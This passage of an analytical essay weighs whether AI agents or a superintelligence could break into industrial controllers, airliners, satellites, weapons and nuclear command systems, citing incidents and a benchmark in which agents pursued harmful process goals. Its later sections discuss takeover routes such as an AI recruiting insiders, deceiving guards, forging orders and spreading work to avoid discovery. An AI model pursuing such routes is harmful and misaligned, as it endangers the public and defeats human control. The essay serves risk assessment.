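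Some observers suggested to E&E News that the attackers used Petro Rabigh to practise before moving on to other targets. FireEye later found the same group at a second critical infrastructure site, which fits this theory but does not prove it. An AI could also practise on the thousands of standard controllers on the open internet. But practising on real victims risks discovery. When Triton was discovered, defenders got a copy of its code, and Schneider began work on a fix for the older controllers it could attack.

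The most serious challenge to the claim that attackers need a copy is an AI that works out the plant for itself. *PCaaD* (2021) described an attacker's "holy grail" as understanding a whole process remotely, from its controllers alone and without disturbing them. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this AI agents could do. It used four real controllers, each from a different manufacturer, connected to simulated processes involving tanks and heaters. The agents received a controller's network address, a description of the process, some live readings and a harmful goal, such as holding a tank above a certain level for 30 seconds. They were not given the control program or told which protocol the controller used.

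The agents reached the goal in 75 of 240 runs. In 98 runs they never read any data from the controller, and in another 62 they changed something that affected the process but did not reach the full goal. The best model, GPT 5.5, succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, and at least once with every combination of controller and process. The other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15 runs. Newer models would probably do better.

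Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker no longer needs to start with detailed knowledge of a plant, because a capable agent can acquire it by interacting with the system. This is strong evidence that owners should not rely on their plant being hard to understand.

But an agent could take up to 100 actions in each run and check the process after any of them, with no operator to intervene. GPT 5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions. Its 79% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well its code would work without feedback. Even with a live connection, agents did better with more detailed process data. In a matched set of runs, it raised the success rate from 44% to 64% among runs in which the agent had changed something relevant. An attacker separated from the target by an air gap would have no live readings and would have to depend on whatever documents they could steal.

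### Stopping a plant and damaging it

How much testing an attack needs depends on its purpose. Assante and Lee consider it much easier to disrupt a control system than to manipulate the process in a planned way. The intruders at Petro Rabigh seem to have had both options. Security Boulevard's *New Triton Malware Framework Attacks Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reports FireEye's observation that they had a foothold in the main control system and could have developed a way to shut the plant down, but went on to attack the safety system. Attacking the safety system could have caused far more damage, but the intruders made a mistake there that exposed them.

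An attacker who only wants to stop a plant may need no rehearsal. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The hypothetical attacker could falsify one sensor, once, and had only an abstract diagram of how information moved through the plant. The method used the diagram to pick one of the 16 sensors in use. Replacing that sensor's readings with an arbitrary fixed number shut the simulated plant down in about 11 minutes.

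The attacker hardly needed the method, because under normal conditions the same false number caused a shutdown with 15 of the 16 sensors. Those shutdowns took more than two and a half hours on average. Choosing well mainly made the attack faster, which leaves operators less time to notice. The result assumes that the attacker can already falsify a sensor. The simulated plant also stops when it reaches its operating limits, so the attack triggers the protection that prevents lasting damage.

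Lasting damage usually requires the attacker to keep the process in a dangerous state without triggering that protection. In one PLCBench process, the goal was to hold a temperature above 130°C, but a safety trip forced cooling if it rose above 135°C. Agents often pushed the simulated processes into an abnormal state for five seconds but failed to maintain the full goal state for 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether any of this would damage real equipment. The makers of Stuxnet, which was designed to wear out real machines, apparently built a test installation.

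Crude attacks can still do damage. The failed one at Petro Rabigh stopped production for more than a week. In the 2026 attacks on American water utilities, attackers only had to lock operators out of their controls to make some utilities briefly suspend service or deal with sewage floods, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even the WAGO accident would have been a success for an attacker who only wanted to destroy controllers. An owner with a spare could replace a broken controller within days, but might wait months for a custom-built one.

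Whether a shutdown is enough for the attacker also depends on what the target does. A refinery is usually safer when it stops, so its designers make it shut down when something looks wrong. Stopping a city's water pumps may harm people even if the pumps are undamaged, because the city still needs water.

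## Aircraft, satellites and weapons compared

Cascade scenarios often feature aircraft, along with satellites and weapons, partly because an airliner in flight, unlike a refinery, cannot shut itself down when something looks wrong. Owners separate these systems from outsiders in different ways. An airliner's flight controls sit behind one-way links. A satellite is hundreds of kilometres out of reach but takes commands by radio. Many weapons have no direct internet connection but exchange data with other military systems that may have one.

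### Airliners

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the security of avionics, the electronic systems that crews need to fly an aircraft safely. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) divides a typical airliner's networks into three domains:

| Domain | What it contains | What it connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | Flight controls, navigation, smoke detection | Air traffic control by radio, and a few tightly limited links to the airline's systems |
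| Airline information | Pilots' tablets, fault monitoring, maintenance systems | Ground networks at the airport |
| Passenger | Seat screens, cabin lighting, passengers' Wi-Fi | The internet |

An airliner's flight controls need no data from the cabin, so designers can isolate them from anything a passenger sends. A one-way link carries flight data out to the cabin so that passengers can follow the flight on their screens. A switch in the wheels also blocks changes to avionics software unless the plane is on the ground. If the link works as described, a passenger using a model that excels at finding software flaws could attack the seat screens but would have no route to the flight controls.

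An attack is easier to deliver on the ground, where maintenance crews load software and fit replacement parts. GAO warned that a supplier could ship a compromised part, or that malware on a pilot's tablet could spread to systems connected to it. In 2020, vendors were developing tablets that could send instructions to the flight management system in flight. Aircraft networks have also become more open. A 1977 standard limited data to one direction, but a 2005 standard allows two-way traffic, partly so that maintenance crews can learn about faults quickly.

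Nobody had reported a successful attack on an airliner's avionics by October 2020, but few outsiders had checked how well the separation worked. The public evidence for it therefore comes largely from the companies that built it. Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, relied on manufacturers to explain their designs and identify any security problems. Most manufacturers that GAO interviewed did not routinely use independent testers, though Airbus had let French, German and British security agencies attack its systems during development. The FAA accepted five of GAO's six recommendations and rejected the one about periodic independent testing of aircraft already in service.

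Industry officials told GAO that changing one line of safety-critical flight software can take a year and cost about $1 million. If an AI found a flaw in that software, aircraft could keep flying with it long after the manufacturer found out. But the testing that makes changes slow also catches many mistakes before an aircraft flies.

An airliner also depends on radio signals, and anyone with a transmitter can imitate some of them. Two of the systems in GAO's review, one that broadcasts a plane's position and one that exchanges text messages with the ground, do not check who sent a message. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published flaws in the standard for collision-avoidance equipment, but judged that attackers were unlikely to exploit them outside a laboratory. False GPS signals are already common near war zones. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers,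 estimated that they affected 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August.

False signals can mislead a crew, which can be dangerous, but they do not give the sender control of the aircraft. Pilots can compare instruments and ask controllers for help. A transmitter also affects only the aircraft within its range.

### Disputed claims about hacking airliners

Several people have made claims that an attacker could get further than this, but manufacturers or regulators have disputed most of them. In 2013, the researcher Hugo Teso used second-hand aircraft equipment and a simulator to demonstrate an attack on a flight management system. The FAA replied that the technique would not work on certified flight hardware and could not stop a pilot from overriding the autopilot.

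Two years later, an FBI affidavit stated that the researcher Chris Roberts had described breaking into seat entertainment systems and once making an engine climb. Roberts said the FBI had taken his remarks out of context, and Boeing said its entertainment systems were isolated from flight and navigation systems. Prosecutors did not charge him.

In 2016, a team from the US Department of Homeland Security broke into the systems of a parked Boeing 757 by radio within two days, without help from anyone on board. Robert Hickey, who led the work, revealed this in 2017 but kept the details classified. Boeing, which had watched the test, said nobody had hacked the flight controls. Both accounts could be true, because an aircraft has many other systems to break into.

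The most detailed dispute concerns the Boeing 787. Ruben Santamarta of IOActive found some of the aircraft's software on an unprotected Boeing server, and in 2019 he reported several flaws in a component that serves the crew and maintenance staff. He suggested an attacker might be able to move from there towards the avionics. Boeing replied that he had studied only one part of the network and had no access to the whole system. It said its own tests, in a laboratory and on an aircraft, had shown that the flaws could not affect any critical system.

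Santamarta had a copy of the software but no aircraft to test a complete attack on. A current AI model could probably find the same flaws much faster, but Boeing could still make the same objection. Boeing did not publish its tests, however, so outsiders could not check the result. GAO reports that the company then set up a formal program for researchers to report flaws.

### Satellites

A satellite's distance protects it from physical access, but its operators must be able to send it commands by radio. This used to require a ground station that few people could afford. Now a working station can cost less than $10,000, and cloud companies rent out time on theirs. A well-protected satellite therefore depends on a secret cryptographic key to keep strangers from commanding it. It uses the key to check where each command came from.

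The best-known attack on a satellite service did not involve the satellite's own computers. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the KA-SAT satellite for internet access. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), from the company that owns the satellite, explains how they did it:

1. They used a misconfigured VPN device to get into the network that managed the service.
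2. They moved through that network to the part that controlled customers' modems.
3. They sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect.

Large numbers of modems across Europe went offline within about 45 minutes. Viasat found no sign that the attackers had compromised the satellite or tampered with the modems' software. Government customers on the same satellite kept their service because Viasat managed them separately. A factory reset could repair the modems, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to restore service faster. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, cites a *Washington Post* report that US officials blamed the Russian military.

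In this attack, the management network gave access to thousands of devices at once, much as the gateway did in Booz Allen's factory laboratory. The intruders got in through a configuration mistake, and Viasat's account does not mention an unknown software flaw.

Older evidence suggests that intruders nearly took command of a satellite itself. In 2011, a commission that advises the US Congress on China reported that someone had interfered with NASA's Terra satellite twice in 2008, for at least two minutes and then for at least nine. The intruder completed every step needed to command the satellite but sent no commands. The commission did not establish who was responsible, and China denied involvement.

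### Tests on satellites and their software

Two authorised tests in 2023 involved attacks on satellites in orbit. In April, a team from the French company Thales attacked OPS-SAT, a small research satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA). The team started with the ordinary access that outside experimenters had, exploited several flaws, and altered the images the satellite sent to Earth. ESA kept control of the satellite throughout, and the systems that operate it were off limits to the team.

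In August, five teams competed to hack Moonlighter, a satellite the US military had put into orbit for this purpose. One task was to bypass a restriction on which places the satellite could photograph. The organisers kept the part open to attack separate from the systems that operated the satellite. Both tests show that skilled people can exploit flaws on a satellite once they have an account or a link, but neither required the teams to get that access themselves.

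*Space Odyssey* (2023), by Johannes Willbold and colleagues, examined the core systems that those tests avoided. The hardest part was obtaining the software, which took a long period of persuasion and contracts. The team got the firmware of three satellites: ESTCube-1, an Estonian student satellite that had already stopped operating; OPS-SAT; and the University of Stuttgart's Flying Laptop. In a release carried by the German science news service idw, co-author Ali Abbasi called the people who shared their firmware "really brave".

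The team found 13 vulnerabilities without attacking any satellite in orbit. ESTCube-1 and one of OPS-SAT's radio links did not check who was sending commands, so anyone with a suitable ground station could have sent them. Flying Laptop encrypted its commands but could not confirm that they came from its operators. The team ran its own code on the main computers of ESTCube-1 and OPS-SAT, using rebuilt hardware for one and an emulator for the other.

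These were small research satellites, so the results may not apply to large commercial or military ones. The team also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, who described 17 satellites. Nine of these had measures to keep outsiders from taking control and three had none. For the other five, the respondents did not know or would not say. Keeping the protocol obscure was as common as encrypting it.

In Ruhr University Bochum's *Satellite security lags decades behind the state of the art*, another co-author, Moritz Schloegel, warns that missing documentation doesn't necessarily protect a satellite, because people can reverse-engineer its software. They still need a copy of the software, but copies may be getting easier to find. NASA publishes a flight software framework that several missions have used. In *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems*,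 Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues (2026) scanned 126 public code collections and recorded 2,827 possible weaknesses. They rated 72% of these as medium severity or higher, and 81% were in code that the projects' own developers had written.

Those figures come from automated tools, and Idan and colleagues note that they do not show any particular mission to be exploitable. A model like Mythos Preview could work out which of the listed weaknesses are real. Operators may then be slow to fix them, because they have to test an update thoroughly on the ground and send it over a slow, intermittent radio link. An attacker would still need to get a command accepted, which is easy on a satellite like ESTCube-1 and much harder on one that checks its commands properly.

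### Conventional weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is the strongest evidence that military systems are within hackers' reach. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's 2012 to 2017 tests of major weapons under development and found that nearly all the weapons tested had flaws serious enough to threaten their missions. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third displayed a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

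Most of this took little skill. Some weapons ran commercial or open-source software with the default password, which testers looked up online. One program had fixed only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws again. Operators often noticed nothing. In one test, an alarm detected the intruders, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

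The relevance of these results to an outside attacker depends on how much access the testers started with. GAO distinguishes between remote users, "near-siders" who have physical access to a system but no permission to use it, and insiders who have both. At least one weapon kept out remote users but not near-siders or insiders. Officials from one program complained that the testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. The testing organisations replied that this extra help made up for the limited time they had, since most tests lasted days or weeks while a real adversary could work for months or years.

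The testers' reply makes sense for a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit people and steal documents. In 2016, for example, the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data about American military aircraft from defence contractors. The reply makes less sense for an attacker whose only advantage is finding flaws, because the test organisers supplied knowledge and access that attacker would lack. For most of the weapons, GAO's public account leaves out where the testers started, so nobody can use it to estimate how often an outsider would succeed.

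The tests may also have missed many flaws. They generally left out industrial control components and devices that cannot connect to the internet, and one team was not allowed to attack through classified networks. But the weapons were still under development, and their builders could fix problems before delivery. The tests are also at least nine years old.

Recent GAO reports suggest that the Pentagon may not find problems early, though they do not repeat the 2018 review. Two B-52 bomber programs, one for new engines and one for a new radar, plan to run important cybersecurity tests only after production starts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Pentagon guidance recommended testing during development, when flaws are easier to fix. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's testing office, which had 173 weapon programs to oversee in 2025,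 has lost many of its civilian staff, and that some of those who remain now oversee types of weapon they know little about.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, computers and people that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to the forces. It is the part of a cascade scenario with the worst possible outcome. The public knows very little about its security, and outsiders cannot get its software or see any test results.

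An American system for sending messages to nuclear forces has been protected partly by its age. In 2016, GAO reported that it ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with modern storage in 2019. Jason Rossi, who commanded the unit that maintained the system, told the news site C4ISRNET that nobody can hack something that has no internet address. That is true of attacks over the internet, but the controllers at Natanz were attacked even though they were not online, and an attack could also reach a missile base through the spare parts and software people bring in.

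Old equipment can also fail without an attacker. In October 2010, a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for most of an hour, and the Air Force blamed a hardware fault. The loss of contact did not give anyone else control of the missiles. Launching them normally requires valid codes and commands from two separate launch centres, each with a crew of two.

The United States is now replacing much of this equipment. GAO's 2026 assessment covers new land-based missiles, missile submarines, and aircraft that relay orders to submarines. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Herbert Lin, who co-edited the 2009 National Research Council report on cyberattack, argues that commanders will want new functions, which will make the system more complex and therefore harder to secure. The old system's good record is therefore weak evidence of how safe its replacement will be.

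Lin is also concerned about equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might break into a satellite or radio network to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and the victim might think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike. Leaders with less time to decide would have less chance to discover the mistake. An intruder could therefore contribute to a nuclear war without controlling any weapons. The physicist James Acton has made a similar argument about warning satellites that detect both nuclear and conventional missiles.

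Andrew Futter's *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) distinguishes attacks that would cause a launch from attacks that would prevent one. An attacker might prevent a launch by breaking a communications link, but to cause one they would have to produce an order that trained crews accept as genuine. Communications are a weak point in both cases. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that Pentagon investigators in the 1990s found an electronic back door into the naval network that carries launch orders to submarines. The navy then changed its procedures so that crews would confirm an unexpected order.

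No hacker is publicly known to have taken control of a nuclear weapon, but this is only modestly reassuring because governments would probably keep such an event secret. Any security these weapons have depends on codes, crews and procedures as well as software, so an AI that finds software flaws would have a direct advantage against only some of their protections.

### Stopping a service without touching the machine

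An attacker can do serious harm without reaching the equipment people worry about. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to get into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They encrypted the company's files and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut down the pipeline in case the attack spread to its controls, and restarted it five days later. By then, panic buying had emptied many petrol stations in the southeast. Investigators found no evidence that the criminals had reached the controls.

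The largest disruption of this kind was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, largely because it could not get its crew-scheduling systems working properly again, although its aircraft could still fly. The error spread quickly because CrowdStrike's customers trusted its updates and installed them automatically.

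In September 2025, criminals attacked Collins Aerospace check-in software that many airlines share. Staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin had to check passengers in by hand, and Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. The attack disrupted travel much as grounding the planes would have, although the hackers did not access any aircraft's flight controls.

After the Viasat attack, more than 5,800 German wind turbines lost remote monitoring and control, as The Stack's *Viasat attack caused by misconfigured VPN* reports. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, so the harm depended on how long they could run without maintenance staff watching them.

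Disruption is easier than seizure partly because the attacker has more targets to choose from. An attacker trying to seize a machine needs every step of the attack to work, but one trying to stop a service may need to break only one of the systems it depends on. If a service depends on ten systems and the attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each (invented numbers), the chance of breaking at least one is about 40%. The systems a service depends on are often ordinary office computers and widely sold software, where skill at finding flaws is most useful.

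The damage from disruption is usually easier to reverse. Colonial could restart its pumps, and airport staff could use pen and paper. But the harm can be lasting if a hospital loses its records during an emergency, or an army loses its satellite link in the first hours of an invasion. Disrupting systems such as airport check-in, however, does little to help an attacker who wants to crash a particular plane or fire a particular missile.

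| Target | What is connected | What is separate | Who holds copies | Disruption of the service | Seizure of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Cabin internet, airline and maintenance systems, radio | Flight controls, behind one-way links and limited connections | Manufacturers and suppliers; some parts and software have reached outsiders | Thousands of flights cancelled through failures in ground software | No public demonstration on an airliner in flight |
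| Satellites | Ground networks, customers' modems, the command radio | The main computer, if it checks who sends commands | Operators and builders; some flight software is public | Tens of thousands of modems disabled in 2022 | Near-command of Terra in 2008; partial control of OPS-SAT in an authorised test |
| Conventional weapons | Other military systems, maintenance equipment | Varies by weapon, and mostly secret | Militaries and contractors; spies have stolen some designs | Testers caused crashes and shutdowns | Testers took full control of some weapons under development, often from an unknown starting point |
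| Nuclear command and control | Warning sensors and communications, some shared with conventional forces | Launch equipment, protected by codes and crews | Governments and their contractors | Contact lost with 50 missiles in 2010, through a hardware fault | No publicly known case |

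## Would a general superintelligence gain access anyway?

People who worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking, reason that a system so far ahead of humans at finding flaws probably has great general ability. That ability would also put it ahead at planning, deception, intelligence-gathering and engineering, which spies and saboteurs have used to reach isolated machines. The system would therefore probably reach them too. Skill at finding flaws alone does not guarantee this, because it does not supply an employee willing to help, a plant to rehearse on or a technician with a laptop.

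This argument is much harder to dismiss than the claim that skill at finding flaws leads directly to access. In this argument, that skill is a sign of general ability, and the attacker gets in by using that general ability.

### Turning one skill into others

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought could help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. The AI would not need all six at the start, because one that was very good at AI research could build itself social skills. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on the same chapter, quotes Bostrom as placing all other intellectual abilities within such a system's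 "indirect reach". A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI could get money by hacking, then use the money and ordinary social skill to get researchers to help. In a similar way, it could get someone to carry a drive into a guarded building.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with that degree of social manipulation skill could recruit people better than all intelligence services combined, so it would almost by definition find an insider somewhere. But the definition is not evidence that any AI will have such a skill. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, states the premise as the AI having "the cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on earth. This assumes that the AI has the physical means to control an isolated machine,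 which is the point in dispute.

Bostrom's conclusion also has conditions. He argues that a superintelligence would probably reshape the earth's resources to suit its goals, and that people can know this "without knowing anything about the detailed means". But he assumes that the AI has no intellectual peers and that humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. He probably had in mind measures that restrain the AI itself, though humans also arrange a well-guarded air gap in advance.

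### Routes that nobody has thought of

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans cannot list the routes a smarter opponent would find, so closing every known route proves little. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists "How can AI threaten us when it's stuck inside a computer?" among the questions the chapter answers. A speaker quoted in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* compares people to a dog trying to guess how its owner might kill it. The dog might think of biting, but not of the other methods.

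Attackers have found routes that defenders did not foresee. Stuxnet, for example, used the centrifuges' own protection system to attack them. A system may therefore have a way in even if its defenders can't think of one.

However, an owner can sometimes block a whole class of routes without identifying each one. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that the laws of physics would constrain a superintelligence as they constrain people. If no signal or object reaches a computer, even routes the owner hasn't imagined will fail. But a useful machine nearly always needs something from outside. The argument from unknown routes is therefore strong for a plant that accepts files from 40 contractors, but weaker for a sealed device that accepts almost nothing.

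The argument is also about who would win, not about any particular machine. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that humanity would lose even if the AI never reached some isolated computers. An AI that could get what it wanted by easier means would have no reason to attack those computers.

### Whether the skills come together

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that preceded humanity's rise. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. If so, a superintelligence might have no more control over people than an elephant, with its far bigger brain, has over mice.

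Today's models show that an AI can have one of these skills without another. In Booz Allen's tests, seven models that scored zero for finding flaws in compiled software still broke into a company network. Progress may also be uneven because some skills are easier to practise. A model looking for memory errors learns within seconds whether it has found one, and can try again thousands of times. But a model learning to recruit vetted employees would have to wait weeks to find out whether each attempt had worked, and some of the employees would report it.

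In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that training AI models on valuable tasks such as coding makes them smarter in a way that is not strongly correlated with power. People become powerful mostly because others trust them or accept their authority. A guard, for example, will admit someone with the right badge but not a brilliant physicist without one.

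One reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals could combine the skills of a physicist with those of a politician. Copies would find it easier to coordinate than human conspirators do. They would still need a badge to get in, though they could try to forge one or deceive somebody who has one. Evidence that AI already argues better in writing than skilled people suggests that its social skills are not far behind its technical ones, but no experiment has tested whether it can deceive guards.

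### Facts that no amount of thinking reveals

An attacker cannot work out everything it needs to know from general knowledge. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known attempt to show how little such limits would matter. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information per second. After about six weeks, people have some 4.2 million bits. Over the following decades, with more messages, they work out much of the physics of the universe the messages came from. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have considered general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

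Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that it gives no information about anything uncorrelated with it. Physical laws are well suited to deduction because they are simple and affect everything, so even an apple provides evidence of them.

A random cryptographic key, by contrast, can't be inferred from facts about the owner, the building or the laws of physics. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values, and a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. An attacker who has intercepted messages encrypted with the key does have evidence about it, and the key is then protected by the amount of computation needed to use that evidence. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no shortcut, so a superintelligence might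 find one, but it would have nothing to analyse if the key had never left a sealed device.

An unpublished wiring plan falls between the two. Engineers follow standards and habits, so a capable AI could guess most of a plan from similar plants. But suppose an electrician connected a motor to whichever of 16 terminals was easiest to reach that day. If the AI has no evidence favouring any terminal, it has four bits of uncertainty (2⁴ = 16), and more reasoning will not reduce it. One photograph or the answers to four well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the terminal.

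If an attacker cannot deduce a fact about a system, that protects the owner only while the attacker also cannot observe or steal the information. A superintelligence would presumably know which facts it was missing, and it might find one in an electrician's photograph stored on a contractor's computer.

The second half of Yudkowsky's story also depends on observation. The humans cannot do anything to the aliens for a million years, until the aliens tell them how to signal back. The humans then talk their way onto the aliens' internet, learn how it works by using it, and pay an unsuspecting helper to mix some vials. Despite their intelligence, they depend on the aliens for a communication channel and on the helper for physical work.

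### Outcomes that nobody can predict

An attacker who knows the present state of a system may still be unable to predict what it will do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this objection on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. More precise measurement helps little. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. At that rate, measuring the position a million times more precisely lets a player predict only about nine more bounces (5⁹ is roughly two million).

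Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also make parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. They say nobody has settled how far chaos affects the brain as a whole, so this limit on manipulation is possible but not established.

A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that a good planner avoids plans that need such predictions. Another commenter, on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, noted that the more someone controls events, the less they need to forecast them. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without predicting the weather. Unless the attacker's code can correct its own mistakes, this argument is weaker for air-gapped systems, where the attacker usually gets no feedback.

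### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely, but think people can stop very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and learning it takes experience inside the organisation. Experiments on people and institutions are slow and costly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

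An air gap is a clear example of such a limit, because it is a physical feature of the facility. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not argue that the claim holds for weapons.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) gives the reply of people who expect superintelligence soon, arguing that AI need not keep learning as slowly as it does today. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. An AI that learned from experience at least as efficiently as those teenagers would need fewer rehearsals before attacking a plant, though it might still need one.

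The AI Futures Project also argues that a superintelligence would use espionage as well as hacking, so defenders could not rely on ordinary cybersecurity. It illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but Mossad would replace the victim's phone with a piece of uranium. The argument is right, but espionage has limits too. Even Stuxnet, apparently the work of two states, only delayed one isolated plant.

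Physical work, unlike thinking, is also visible to others, because somebody has to buy equipment, rent a workshop and meet the employee. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that autonomous weapons need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, while software agents can copy themselves and strike without any of these. This comparison applies to software agents on connected networks, not to those trying to cross an air gap. Dubber and Lazar believe that AI cyberattacks could be catastrophic, but they too complain that accounts of superintelligence leave the mechanism of harm vague.

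### Years, money and many copies

If a superintelligence had ten years, a large fortune and thousands of copies of itself, some of the obstacles raised in the objections would only delay its access.

| Objection | How the system could get round it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Its skills are uneven | Train the weak ones, or hire people who have them | Little, except for skills it cannot practise without alerting somebody |
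| Some facts need observation | Steal documents, or question people who have seen the site | A full barrier for facts that nobody will reveal and no reachable computer holds |
| Some outcomes are unpredictable | Choose plans that do not depend on them | A serious risk of failure if the code must work once, without feedback |
| Physical steps take time | Wait | Only delay, unless the owner changes the system first |
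| Physical steps leave traces | Divide the work among people who each know little | A risk of discovery that grows with the number of people involved |
| Guards and operators obey authority | Forge orders, or deceive someone who has authority | Procedures that still work when honest staff are fooled |

Running more copies of a superintelligence speeds up its work but doesn't give it new information. A million copies can deduce no more about a random key than one copy can. Nearly identical copies may also make the same mistake about a plant.

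Patience is more valuable, but only if nobody discovers the attempt. As an invented example, if a usable route into a site has a 10% chance of opening each year, an attacker who can wait undisturbed has about a 65% chance of getting one within ten years. If there is also a 20% chance each year that somebody discovers the attempt and ends it for good, and a 70% chance that nothing happens, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is one in three, even if it can wait indefinitely. Traces therefore matter more than delays, because an attacker can wait out a slow delivery schedule, but waiting doesn't help once the owner has found the infected laptop and replaced every controller.

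### Could anything disprove "it would find a way"?

People who claim that a general superintelligence would gain access anyway usually do not specify a deadline, budget or target. If an AI fails to reach an isolated machine, they can say that it was not intelligent enough or needed more time. The claim may still be true, but because they can explain any failure this way, evidence can neither refute it nor support it much.

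Defenders of the claim often compare it to chess, where anyone can predict that a top program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. That prediction is reasonable because such programs have won many thousands of games under fixed rules and from equal starting positions. There is no comparable record of superintelligences attacking air-gapped systems. The starting position also matters, since even a perfect player with only a king will normally lose to a beginner who knows how to checkmate with a king and queen.

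The opposing view has a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough in AI should not make people more sceptical of their position, because their position is about AI's slow effects on society rather than the speed of technical progress. They have made at least one forecast that could prove wrong, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discounted in advance any experiments that use charitable donations, because people often give to charity anyway.

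A version of "it would find a way" that is open to evidence would specify the kind of system, the kind of site, the budget and the time allowed. It would also make predictions about the years before a superintelligence exists:

1. Models that improve at finding flaws also improve at planning, deception and intelligence-gathering, without separate training for each.
2. Attacks that a model prepares from documents alone come to work on the first attempt almost as often as attacks it has rehearsed.
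3. In authorised exercises, agents with money and a telephone but no network route get code into isolated test sites more often with each generation.
4. Real campaigns against isolated systems need fewer people and less preparation, and more of them achieve sabotage as well as spying.

If scores for writing exploits kept rising for several years while results on the third test stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Steady gains on all four tests would be a good reason to believe it, even if nobody could say how a superintelligence would gain access. The fourth test is the hardest to measure because so many attacks on isolated systems go unnoticed.

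A government could run the third test at a disused plant, with contractors and guards doing their normal jobs. The staff would have to consent, and people who know someone may try to fool them are harder to fool, so a failure by the AI would be weaker evidence than a success.

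## What a scenario of simultaneous attacks assumes

A patient superintelligence might eventually get into one isolated machine. For simultaneous attacks, it has to get into many and use them all at about the same time. In a typical scenario, pilots lose control of airliners, operators lose control of satellites, and missile batteries fire or stop working, all within an hour.

Even if every one of those systems has flaws and the AI can find them, the scenario needs six more things to be true:

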